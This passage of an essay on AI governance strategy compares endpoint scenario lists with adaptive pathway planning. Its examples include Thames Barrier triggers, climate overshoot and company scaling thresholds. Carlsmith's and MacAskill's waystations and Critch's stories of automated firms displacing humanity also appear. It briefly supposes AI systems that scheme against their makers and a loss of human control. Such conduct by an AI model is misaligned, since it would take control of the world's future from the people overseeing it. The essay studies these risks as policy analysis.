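| Storm level at the barrier exceeds 6.5 m | Improve or replace the barrier, and raise the downstream walls by another 1–1.5 m | 2070 |
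| The barrier again closes 50 times a year on average | Raise the upstream walls by another 0.5 m | 2090 |

The limit is 50 closures because engineers need time between them to maintain the gates. Raising the walls upstream allows operators to let higher tides up the river, so the number of closures falls and then begins to climb again.

Builders have to finish each job before the water reaches the threshold, so planners use a forecast of when the barrier will close 50 times in a year to decide when to start on the walls. In *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, Brand and Haigh describe a model that simulates many possible futures of sea level, storms and river flow. Its results helped to move the deadline for London's first upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, but the required heights stayed the same.

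A simple calculation shows how much the pace of change matters. If a signpost doubles every d years and the response takes L years to prepare, work has to begin when the signpost reaches

trigger = limit × 2^(−L/d)

Suppose new walls take 15 years to build and closures double every 15 years (these numbers are also invented). Work should then begin at 25 closures a year. If closures instead double every ten years, a city that waits for 25 will reach 50 after ten years, five years before the walls are ready, so it should have started at about 18.

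Regular monitoring gives planners a chance to catch such a change. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes a review of the estuary's condition every five years and an update of the whole plan every ten. That is frequent enough for sea level, which changes slowly and is fairly easy to measure. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that changes in extreme floods are much harder to detect, because rivers vary so much from year to year.

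Planners can also delay reaching a threshold. According to the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary*, operators will stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods from 2035, which will reduce the number of closures and prolong its life.

The largest decision is what to do about the barrier, and there are seven options, including improving it and building a new one downstream. Four of them have very similar balances of costs and benefits, so choosing today would gain little. But design and construction take so long that the Agency must choose by 2040 to have the result working by 2070. Until it chooses, it needs rights to land for every option, in an estuary where demand for land is very high. Settling on one design now would avoid that expense but leave no alternative if the design proved wrong.

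### A target for 2100

Climate models use "representative concentration pathways", which describe how greenhouse gases might build up over time. The word "pathway" was chosen to draw attention to the trajectory as well as the long-term level, according to a 2010 paper by Moss and colleagues cited in the glossary of *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, from the IPCC, the UN's climate science body. The lowest pathway, RCP2.6, shows why the trajectory matters. It is named for the extra energy that the Earth retains around 2100, about 2.6 watts per square metre. The name doesn't show that this figure peaks at about 3 before 2100 and then declines.

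Even so, many scenario writers continued to set their targets for 2100. In *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal* (2019), Rogelj, Huppmann and colleagues explained how this affected the scenarios. A typical model calculates the cheapest way to meet a limit at the end of the century, and it discounts future costs, so a dollar spent later counts for less than a dollar spent now. Suppose avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide today costs $50, and removing a tonne from the air in 60 years costs $300. At a discount rate of 5%, the later cost is worth 300 / 1.05^60, or about $16 today. The cheapest plan in the model is therefore to emit the tonne now and remove it later.

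This produces an overshoot, in which the world exceeds its temperature limit for decades and then cools back down. Suppose one path emits 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and then stops, while another emits 900 billion and later removes 300 billion. Warming rises roughly in line with net total emissions, by about 0.46°C per 1,000 billion tonnes in the setup that Rogelj and colleagues used. Both paths end at about the same temperature, but the second is about 0.14°C hotter at its peak. Even at the fastest removal rate they tried, 11 billion tonnes a year, removing the extra 300 billion would take 27 years. If the removal technology works less well than expected, the world stays hotter than it would have on the first path.

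They proposed fixing three features of the path instead:

- The year when net emissions of carbon dioxide reach zero, for which they tried 2050, 2060 and 2070.
- The total emitted before then, which largely determines peak warming. They set it through average emissions of between about 11 and 37 billion tonnes a year from 2021.
- The amount removed each year afterwards, from zero to 11 billion tonnes.

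A modeller who does this can no longer justify a higher peak by assuming that carbon will be removed later, and the discount rate has much less effect on the climate result. The lowest peak in the runs by Rogelj and colleagues was about 1.6°C. Their cost figures come from a single model, and they call the figures illustrative, but their criticism of targets for 2100 does not depend on them.

In this case the target specified only the endpoint, so the models could use any route to it, and the one they produced is one that many people would reject. Someone who judged AI plans only by whether the world of 2100 had a safe superintelligence could make the same mistake, because a plan that got through several near-disasters by luck would look as good as one that avoided them.

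An overshoot plan also switches partway, from emitting carbon to removing it. It relies on people in 2080 to keep a promise that others made for them, using machines that may not exist on the necessary scale. To avoid these weaknesses, a plan needs a trigger that people can observe in time, someone who is bound to act on it, and an alternative that is still available.

### Company thresholds as triggers

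AI companies have written triggers into their own rules. In a responsible scaling policy, a company names capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it should have in place before going further. Model tests are the signpost, and a result above the threshold is the trigger. The company then switches to stronger safeguards or pauses until those safeguards are ready.

When the Centre for Future Generations chose the factors for its AI scenarios, in work it finished in April 2025, it considered whether a leading company would cross such a threshold without the required safeguards. Crossing it that way should force a pause "at least in theory", but the Centre was very unsure whether the company would find a way to carry on. It left the question out of its nine core factors.

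In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a reasonable case for the change. If one company stops while close rivals continue, it may hand the lead to a less careful developer without making anyone safer. The Dutch method also lets planners reassess a whole plan when its main assumptions have clearly failed. If the old pledge assumed that other companies would make similar ones, Anthropic could argue that this assumption had failed.

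But under the new condition, Anthropic no longer promises to stop when its rivals are close, which is when a company is most tempted to neglect safety. It would also have to judge the size of its own lead, which it can't observe directly and has an interest in underestimating. The Thames planners revised their plan too, but they brought a date forward because of new evidence and kept the same response, whereas Anthropic changed its response. Dutch flood managers have less freedom to do this, because the law sets a standard for each area that dikes protect. In some areas, the standard is that a critical water level should occur no more than once in 1,250 years.

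OpenAI's threshold did lead to a change of plan. In August 2026 the company could not rule out that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). On September 1 it declared the threshold crossed. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would be able to use the model's full cyber abilities.

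This is better evidence that company triggers can work, because OpenAI announced an unwelcome result and accepted a disadvantage. But the company wrote the threshold, ran the tests and chose the response, so outsiders had to trust its judgement at each stage. The trigger also came late, after OpenAI had built the model, so the company could only choose how to guard it and who could use it. OpenAI could restrict access because it runs the model on computers it controls. If it had let people download the model, as developers do in Open Frontier, and made the same discovery a month later, it could not have taken the model back.

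AI companies may have months between thresholds, rather than the decades that flood planners have. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, February 2026) described the company's first launch at the lower "High" level for cyberattacks, a level it applied as a precaution. Astra reached "Critical" about seven months later. A government that began writing rules after the first announcement would probably not have finished before the second.

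The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, of the length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. If a dangerous ability grew that fast and a safeguard took a year to prepare, work on the safeguard would have to begin when the ability was at one-sixteenth of the dangerous level, where many people would see nothing to worry about.

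The signpost can also become unreliable. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. A company that had set its trigger at 40 hours could not have reliably told when its AI reached that level. The Government Office for Science also expects AI systems to become harder to evaluate as they become more capable, so a trigger set well below the dangerous level leaves more time to respond and can be checked while the tests still work.

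Binding somebody to act is a political problem. One solution, which the Centre for Future Generations lists among its core factors, is a binding agreement between at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, to restrict the development of models above some threshold. Under such an agreement a company could not use a close rival as a reason to drop its own trigger, since the rival would face the same one. But the countries would need ways to check on one another, which is why *AI 2040* puts research on verification before the pause in its story.

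### Steps that nobody can undo

A trigger for changing course is useless if an earlier step has removed the alternative. In discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter raised this objection to the plan's proposal to make AI research public. The commenter argued that there are good arguments both for publishing research and for guarding it against hackers, which suggests that planners should be quite unsure who is right. They should therefore prefer a policy they can amend, and nobody can withdraw a published technique. *AI 2040* also calls for progress to remain reversible, so the objection implies that two of its principles conflict. Another commenter warned that published techniques could make existing downloadable models far more dangerous, and that nobody could recall those models.

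In an invented example, publishing a batch of research has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of doing harm worth −20. Publishing it now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If waiting a year reduces the value by 2 but reveals which case is true, then waiting and publishing only if it is safe is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. If people could instead withdraw the research after a year, when a bad release would have done harm worth only −2, publishing now would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, which is better than waiting. The chance of harm is the same in both cases, and the better policy changes only because the release can be reversed.

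The objection is strong but not decisive, because secrecy can have permanent effects too. If one company used secret research to gain a lead that nobody else could close, other people might lose their say in what happened next, which is a large part of the case for publishing. Planners therefore have to ask which later choices each option, including secrecy, would remove. Some intermediate steps remove fewer choices. For example, two governments could show new research to each other's inspectors for a year before deciding whether to publish it, although some of it would probably leak.

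Waiting can also remove choices. A race that resumed after a long halt would go faster because of the computing power built in the meantime, as it would after a collapsed deal. The indefinite halt sketched in the plan has this problem, since chip factories could keep expanding slowly. A commenter suggested reducing the number of chips instead and banning research into more efficient ones. His proposal would give up a great deal if the halt lasted and everyone used AI safely, but it would keep a second halt possible if the first one failed. The Thames planners face a milder form of the same problem, because if they don't secure the land for a new barrier, somebody else may build on it before they decide.

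## Whether a plan needs a destination

The Thames planners can leave the choice of a new barrier until 2040 because everyone involved shares the aim of keeping London dry. Governments have no shared aim for superintelligence. They can set triggers, gain time and protect their options without deciding which options are worth protecting. A defender of endpoint lists can therefore argue that nobody can rank two paths without first judging the outcomes they lead to.

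Tegmark asks readers of *Life 3.0* which of his worlds they want because he thinks people have to know their goals before they can tell which way to steer. Forethought's *Better Futures* compares two goals with a numerical example. In it, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives is on average 10% as good as the best one achievable. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

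If the average surviving future were instead 90% as good as the best one, the first figure would rise to 18% and the second would fall to 8%. The priorities would reverse even though the chance of survival stayed the same. Nobody can solve either problem completely, so a planner would also have to know how much a year of work could achieve on each, but could not start the comparison without some view of how good the surviving futures are.

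Sometimes a plan needs only a very crude view of its destination. Bostrom has proposed a rule called "maxipok", under which people who care equally about all generations should concentrate entirely on reducing existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this focus would be justified if every likely future were either extremely good or nearly worthless. A list of two possible futures would then be enough. The more the futures in between differ in value, the longer the list has to be.

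In his book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) examines a single ending and deliberately sets aside the transition to it. He supposes that people have built superintelligence safely and used it well, then asks what human life would be for once nothing requires human effort. Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of the book that Bostrom treats the loss of paid work as the shallow version of the problem. In the deep version, tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept and AI could put new knowledge straight into their brains, so even exercise and study would serve no purpose. Bostrom is optimistic overall. He thinks such lives could be full of intense experiences and challenges designed by AI, and that people could find meaning in loving what is good without having to produce it.

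Bostrom's practical reason for asking now is that civilization seems to be approaching a point where people must choose what kind of future they want. Hammerton calls this an excellent point but complains that Bostrom never returns to it. The question could bear quite directly on present choices. If people need to be useful in order to live well, a government might want a law reserving some work for them, and it would have to pass that law before automation removed their bargaining power. If they don't, the law would mostly make goods and medicines more expensive. Two ministers could agree on every probability in a pathway model and still vote differently on the law because they disagreed about whether people need to be useful, a question *Deep Utopia* raises.

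### Many stories with one ending

Someone who has decided what each ending is worth may not need a detailed path if many paths end in the same place. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. The people at the front may change several times, but the group still arrives. Critch calls a process robust if it continues despite such disturbances, and agent-agnostic if it hardly matters who carries out which step.

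He tells one story about AI in several versions. In the first, companies adopt software that replaces their managers, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, in digital currencies that regulators can't follow, until they no longer need people. In the second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks automate too. Governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies, and strict countries loosen their rules or fall behind. In a much faster version, self-running trading organizations spread factories across the Earth from the second year. In every version, machines use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need, and humanity dies out.

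Critch attributes the shared ending to a control loop in which competition rewards faster producers and eliminates slower ones, including people. An analyst who identifies the loop can predict that people will lose ground without predicting whether managers or engineers will lose their jobs first.

The same idea can show that a remedy is misplaced. In another of Critch's stories, two countries each promise to annihilate the other if their monitoring systems detect an attack. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. Giving people the final decision does not prevent the war. In the other version they have it, but the malfunction misinforms them, they follow their public instructions, and everyone still dies. Both versions share the policy of answering major threats with major threats.

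An invented example shows how much this could matter to a planner. Suppose people could lose control of the economy by three independent routes, each with a 60% chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Blocking one route lowers this only to 84%. If all three depend on competitive pressure, and easing that pressure halves the chance of each, the chance of at least one happening falls to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A planner who had studied a single detailed story would probably try to block the route it describes.

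A reviewer of Critch's post objects that the stories assume economic actors always make the most efficient change, whereas large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. The strength of the loop also depends on how much it costs a firm to look after people. Considerate firms might reinvest 95% of their income and ruthless ones 99%, with both earning the same return. By the time the ruthless firms had grown 10,000-fold, the considerate ones would have grown about 6,900-fold. They would be falling behind, but slowly enough for governments to intervene many times. A second reviewer thinks the biggest dangers do involve AIs with goals of their own, and that the post distracts from them.

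Even if Critch is right, his argument supports critics of detailed stories more than defenders of endpoint lists. The loop he predicts is a series of transitions, in which one change keeps leading to another, whoever makes it. All his versions end in extinction, but planners who knew only the ending would have no reason to think about competition. They would learn more from a coarse pathway model that showed the loop and left out the names and dates.

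### Short enough to argue over

Conn fitted Tegmark's twelve worlds onto one page and ended by asking readers what they think the future with AI should look like. Anyone who can read the page can answer. Few of those people would finish the 90 pages of *Plan A*, and many who did would feel unqualified to judge the parts about inspecting chip factories. A democracy that wants its citizens to have a say in the long-term future needs a document as short as Conn's.

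Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI risk, makes a related argument for agreeing on a positive goal. *AI governance needs a theory of victory* compares AI policy to chess. New players often fall into opening traps, and many find it easier to learn one sound arrangement of their pieces than to memorize how to avoid each trap. Working towards one safe state of the world might likewise be easier than trying to prevent each disaster separately. A shared goal might also stop people from undermining one another, since a measure against one danger can make another danger worse.

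The rules of chess define which final positions are wins, but there are no such rules for the aftermath of superintelligence. In the discussion of the theory of victory, a commenter who didn't support human extinction proposed it as one such theory, because some people do support it, seeing AIs as humanity's "mind children". Two people can also choose the same outcome from a short list but have very different plans in mind. One supporter of "Egalitarian Utopia" might want to abolish property by popular vote and another by force, and they would discover their disagreement only when they discussed how to get there.

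### Aims short of a final world

Several writers have tried to keep a sense of direction without choosing a final world. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom proposed that humanity should seek a sustainable trajectory instead of a sustainable state, and compared humanity to a rocket. A rocket can stand on its launch pad indefinitely, and it can coast once it has escaped the Earth. In between, it has to burn fuel at a rate that can't last, and burning less to prolong that stage would bring it down. A planner who accepts the comparison will judge a state by where it leads as well as by how long it could continue.

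The comparison doesn't establish how far the rocket has climbed, so the lesson people draw from it will depend on whether they think humanity could still return to the launch pad.

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith begins with two acceptable outcomes. "Victory" means avoiding a loss of control to AI while gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligence. "Costly non-failure" also avoids the loss of control but gives up some of those benefits. Neither describes a good society. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith counts people as having access to the benefits if they could use superintelligence to cure cancer, even if a totalitarian regime uses it mainly for bad ends. He also does not require permanent safety, because that seems to him like trying to "grip too hard" on the future. He mainly wants safe, superintelligent help with whatever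 comes next.

He then separates how hard the problem is from how well society can deal with it. The "problem profile" consists of technical facts that nobody chooses, such as whether ordinary training tends to produce AIs that scheme against their makers. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles that civilization would survive. The chance of avoiding failure is the sum, over all the problem profiles, of the chance of facing each one times the chance of surviving it:

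P(no failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(no failure | profile)

Suppose the problem has a 40% chance of being easy, a 40% chance of being moderate and a 20% chance of being hard, and that civilization's chances of surviving these cases are 95%, 60% and 10% (the numbers are invented). Its overall chance of survival is 0.38 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 64%. Raising the chance of surviving the moderate case to 80% would add eight percentage points, and raising the chance of surviving the hard case to 40% would add six. If the hard case were twice as likely and the moderate case half as likely, the gains would be four and twelve points. Carlsmith warns against focusing too much on the worst case, though he is also disturbed by how many approaches amount to planning to die if the problem turns out to be hard.

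Competence depends on what he calls security factors. Safety progress widens the range of AI that people can build safely. People use risk evaluation to find the edge of that range and capability restraint to stay inside it. He imagines explorers in a dark cave with patches of slime that give off poison gas when anything touches them. They need a lamp to melt the slime, a flashlight to see it, and enough patience to stand still until the way is clear.

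A waystation is an intermediate state worth aiming for because good outcomes can be reached from it. The table lists Carlsmith's main candidates and some of the work each would leave unfinished.

| Waystation | What it would make easier | What people would still need |
|---|---|---|
| A global pause on the most advanced AI | All the slower work on safety | Somebody to use the time well |
| Enhanced human thinkers, such as emulated brains | Alignment research by minds that have human motives | Limits on the thinkers' own power |
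| Automated alignment researchers | Aligning more capable systems | Grounds for trusting the researchers |
| AI that helps with monitoring and negotiation | Arranging and enforcing a pause | The political will to have one |
| Proofs of safety, or a clear view of how AIs reason | Telling safe systems from unsafe ones | Careless developers to adopt them |
| An influential coalition concerned with safety | Restraint and shared standards | Solutions to the technical problem |
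| Mutual threats to sabotage any dangerous project | Restraint without trust | A way to keep sabotage from becoming war |
| A ban on some kinds of AI, such as general autonomous agents | Using safer tools in the meantime | A decision on whether to lift the ban |

Some of these waystations work best in sequence. Carlsmith says the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favours a global pause followed by enhanced human thinkers, because emulating a brain could take a long time. He doubts that human motives alone would make the second stage safe. People are safe to live alongside partly because none of them can seize the world, and an emulated mind that ran fast and in many copies might be able to. He also thinks planners can pursue several waystations at once if they can explain why each would make the rest of the path much easier.

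William MacAskill's *viatopia* is a more general idea. He used the word in the essay series that began in August 2025 with *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (7 January 2026), he defines it as an intermediate stage from which society is heading for one of the best futures it could have, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. He compares its builders to lost hikers who climb to higher ground without knowing their destination. The idea also covers the "long reflection" that he and Ord promoted earlier, a safe and stable period in which people work out what a flourishing society would be.

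MacAskill rejects utopianism because each generation's perfect society has looked dreadful to later ones. He also rejects solving only the most urgent problems one by one, because superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and planners will need some way to set priorities. He instead suggests pursuing "societal primary goods", which are useful to a society whatever it is aiming for. The phrase adapts the philosopher John Rawls's term for things that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill's examples include scientific knowledge, material abundance, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. He adds conditions that would help a society choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time.

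*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025) compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island, which helps explain why someone might aim for a viatopia. The crew is more likely to arrive if the island is large, visible and near, and if the ship navigates well and can send out small boats to scout. The full paper, *No Easy Eutopia*, discusses the view that the island is small, because only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. A crew that believed this could still improve its instruments before sighting land, but delaying to do so would be a mistake if it could only reach the island by sailing at once.

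MacAskill calls his list provisional, and two of its items are in tension. He wants many futures to remain possible, but he also wants viatopia's institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which is a mild form of lock-in. The goods on the list are also not quite neutral, since someone who wanted a simple farming life for humanity might regard great technological capability as the main obstacle to it.

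Convergence Analysis sets stricter requirements for both the destination and the route. Its "theory of victory" combines an endgame with a strategy for reaching it. In the endgame, existential risk from AI must be negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough to plan the future carefully, and humanity's options must remain open. The strategy must be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily and at once. It must also prescribe some action, which rules out hoping for a technical barrier. The theory should work across different possible futures, so it will probably consist of several conditional plans, like the Dutch water planners' adaptive pathways.

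Convergence Analysis's standard for the endgame, an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, is less strict than it looks. If the risk is constant and the expected time is 300 years, the chance of failure within the next century is 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 28%, which few people would call negligible. At 3,000 years it is about 3%. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* would also require the risk to keep falling. A commenter replied that a constant risk is acceptable if it is small enough that the expected time to failure is many millions of years.

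### A treaty to stop

If the major powers signed a treaty against building superintelligence, and inspectors enforced it for generations, the resulting world would not match any entry on Tegmark's list. In his scenarios where development is halted, the halt depends on a surveillance state, a return to farming or a gatekeeper AI, and a treaty might not need any of these. The other approaches do include such a world, though they classify it differently from one another.

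| Approach | If the treaty lasts forever | If people use it to prepare, then lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's trajectory | Failure, if technology stays far below its limits | A stage on a sustainable trajectory |
| Carlsmith's outcomes and waystations | Costly non-failure, or victory if the benefits come by other means | A waystation |
| MacAskill's viatopia | Failure, if the best futures need superintelligence | A viatopia, if people reflect and choose well |
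| Convergence Analysis's theory of victory | An endgame | Also an endgame, if it lasts long enough to plan |

Goff (2025) summarizes Bostrom's classes of existential catastrophe, including permanent stagnation, in which a civilization lasts a long time but never gets beyond a technological level far below what is possible. By this definition, a peaceful world that kept the treaty forever could belong in the same category as extinction, even if its citizens were content. Whether it did would depend on how far people could advance without superintelligence. Carlsmith leaves open the possibility that they could advance far, since narrow AI or enhanced human thinkers might provide most of the benefits of superintelligence.

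Convergence Analysis considers a moratorium a plausible strategy, though it admits that enforcing one indefinitely would take unprecedented cooperation. It points out that nuclear non-proliferation has largely worked since the end of the Cold War, while disarmament has been less successful. It also says that a moratorium would guarantee existential security as long as it succeeded, which is true but gives no reason to expect success. A moratorium would, however, keep open the option of building superintelligence later, which a failed launch would not.

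Some of the disagreement comes from the word "lasting", which arithmetic can clarify. Suppose that each year the treaty has a 0.5% chance of collapsing into a new race and a 1% chance of ending deliberately because people have learned to build superintelligence safely. If it can end only in these two ways, the chance that it ends safely is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two-thirds. Either doubling the yearly chance of a safe end or halving the yearly chance of collapse would raise this to 80%. If the treaty also banned safety research and the chance of a safe end fell to zero, it would be certain to collapse eventually.

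Negotiators of a treaty banning superintelligence would have to decide whether the ban was a permanent destination or a temporary waystation. If they wanted a destination, they might ban every step towards superintelligence, including research into how to align it, and try to drive the yearly chance of collapse towards zero. If they wanted a waystation, they would fund that research and agree on the conditions for lifting the ban. Supporters of both aims might sign the same treaty in the first year and fight over it in the tenth, when somebody proposed the first safety experiments.

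### Three premises

The case for pathway models can be put as a short argument:

1. Actions change the chances of transitions. They do not change the final worlds themselves.
2. The value of an action depends on which worlds people can still reach after it, and on how likely each of them is.
3. Therefore, nobody can rank actions from a list of final worlds alone.

The first premise is nearly right. Nobody can act directly on the year 2200, but people can sign treaties, train models and pass laws that make some futures more likely. Thought and invention are apparent exceptions. Reading *Deep Utopia* may lead someone to value a world without work more highly, but this changes only their ranking of possible worlds. Someone who invents a new kind of institution seems to add a final world to the list, but it is simpler to say that the world was always possible and its probability has risen from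 almost zero.

Critch's processes pose a more serious problem. If another company takes over when one is shut down, the shutdown changes who takes the next step but hardly changes the chance that someone takes it. A planner who models transitions in too much detail will overrate such actions. The premise still holds if the transitions are between broad states of the world, such as people controlling the economy and people having lost control of it. Easing competition then counts as a large change and shutting down one company as a small one.

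The second premise is incomplete because routes also matter in themselves. In Convergence Analysis's account of early nuclear policy, Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both wanted a single international authority to control nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about how to establish it. Russell proposed in 1945 that the United States use its temporary monopoly to impose disarmament, and he accepted that this might take one or two short wars. Einstein rejected preventive war, arguing that even victory would leave Western Europe in ruins, and hoped that the Soviet bloc would eventually accept an offer of federation. Somebody who shares Nozick's historical view of justice would object to Russell's plan even if it cost no lives. Bostrom's 2026 models also take the route into account, since they include the deaths that occur while a launch is delayed.

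The premise also needs the values that the first argument for endpoints demanded. In symbols, the value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ P(e | a) × v(e)

where e runs over the final worlds, v(e) is how good each one is, and any costs or wrongs along the way come off the total. A pathway model supplies P(e | a) but has no way to supply v(e).

Those values can often be rough. Suppose action A has a 10% chance of leading to extinction, a 60% chance of leading to a benevolent AI dictator, and a 30% chance of leading to a free society run by people. For action B the chances are 30%, 10% and 60%. Extinction is worth 0, the free society 1, and the dictatorship some number d between them. A is then worth 0.6d + 0.3 and B is worth 0.1d + 0.6, so A is better if d is above 0.6. A minister can choose between them without a full theory of the good life, but she does need to decide whether life under the dictator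 would be more than 60% as good as life in the free society. She needs the probabilities to work out that threshold.

The conclusion follows once the premises include these changes, but it depends on the word "alone". It would not hold if each action led with certainty to one final world, because choosing an action would then be the same as choosing a world, and the list would be enough. Tegmark's Omegas come close to this position once Prometheus can do whatever they ask, but no present government is near it.

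A minister who picks the best world and works towards it still has to guess which actions make that world more likely, so a defender of lists can't avoid transition probabilities by objecting that they are mostly guesses. If she had no idea which actions made that world more likely, she could still use the list to rule out some aims, which is useful. But however carefully she had ranked the worlds, she would have no reason to prefer one action over another in pursuit of the remaining aims.

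The same argument works against pathway models. In the invented race between governments, two policies had different chances of ending in Good, and one looked better only because somebody had named that box "Good". If the box contained Tegmark's benevolent dictator, readers who put d at 0.2 and 0.9 would both accept the calculation but could still disagree about whether the policy more likely to lead there was worth its drawbacks.
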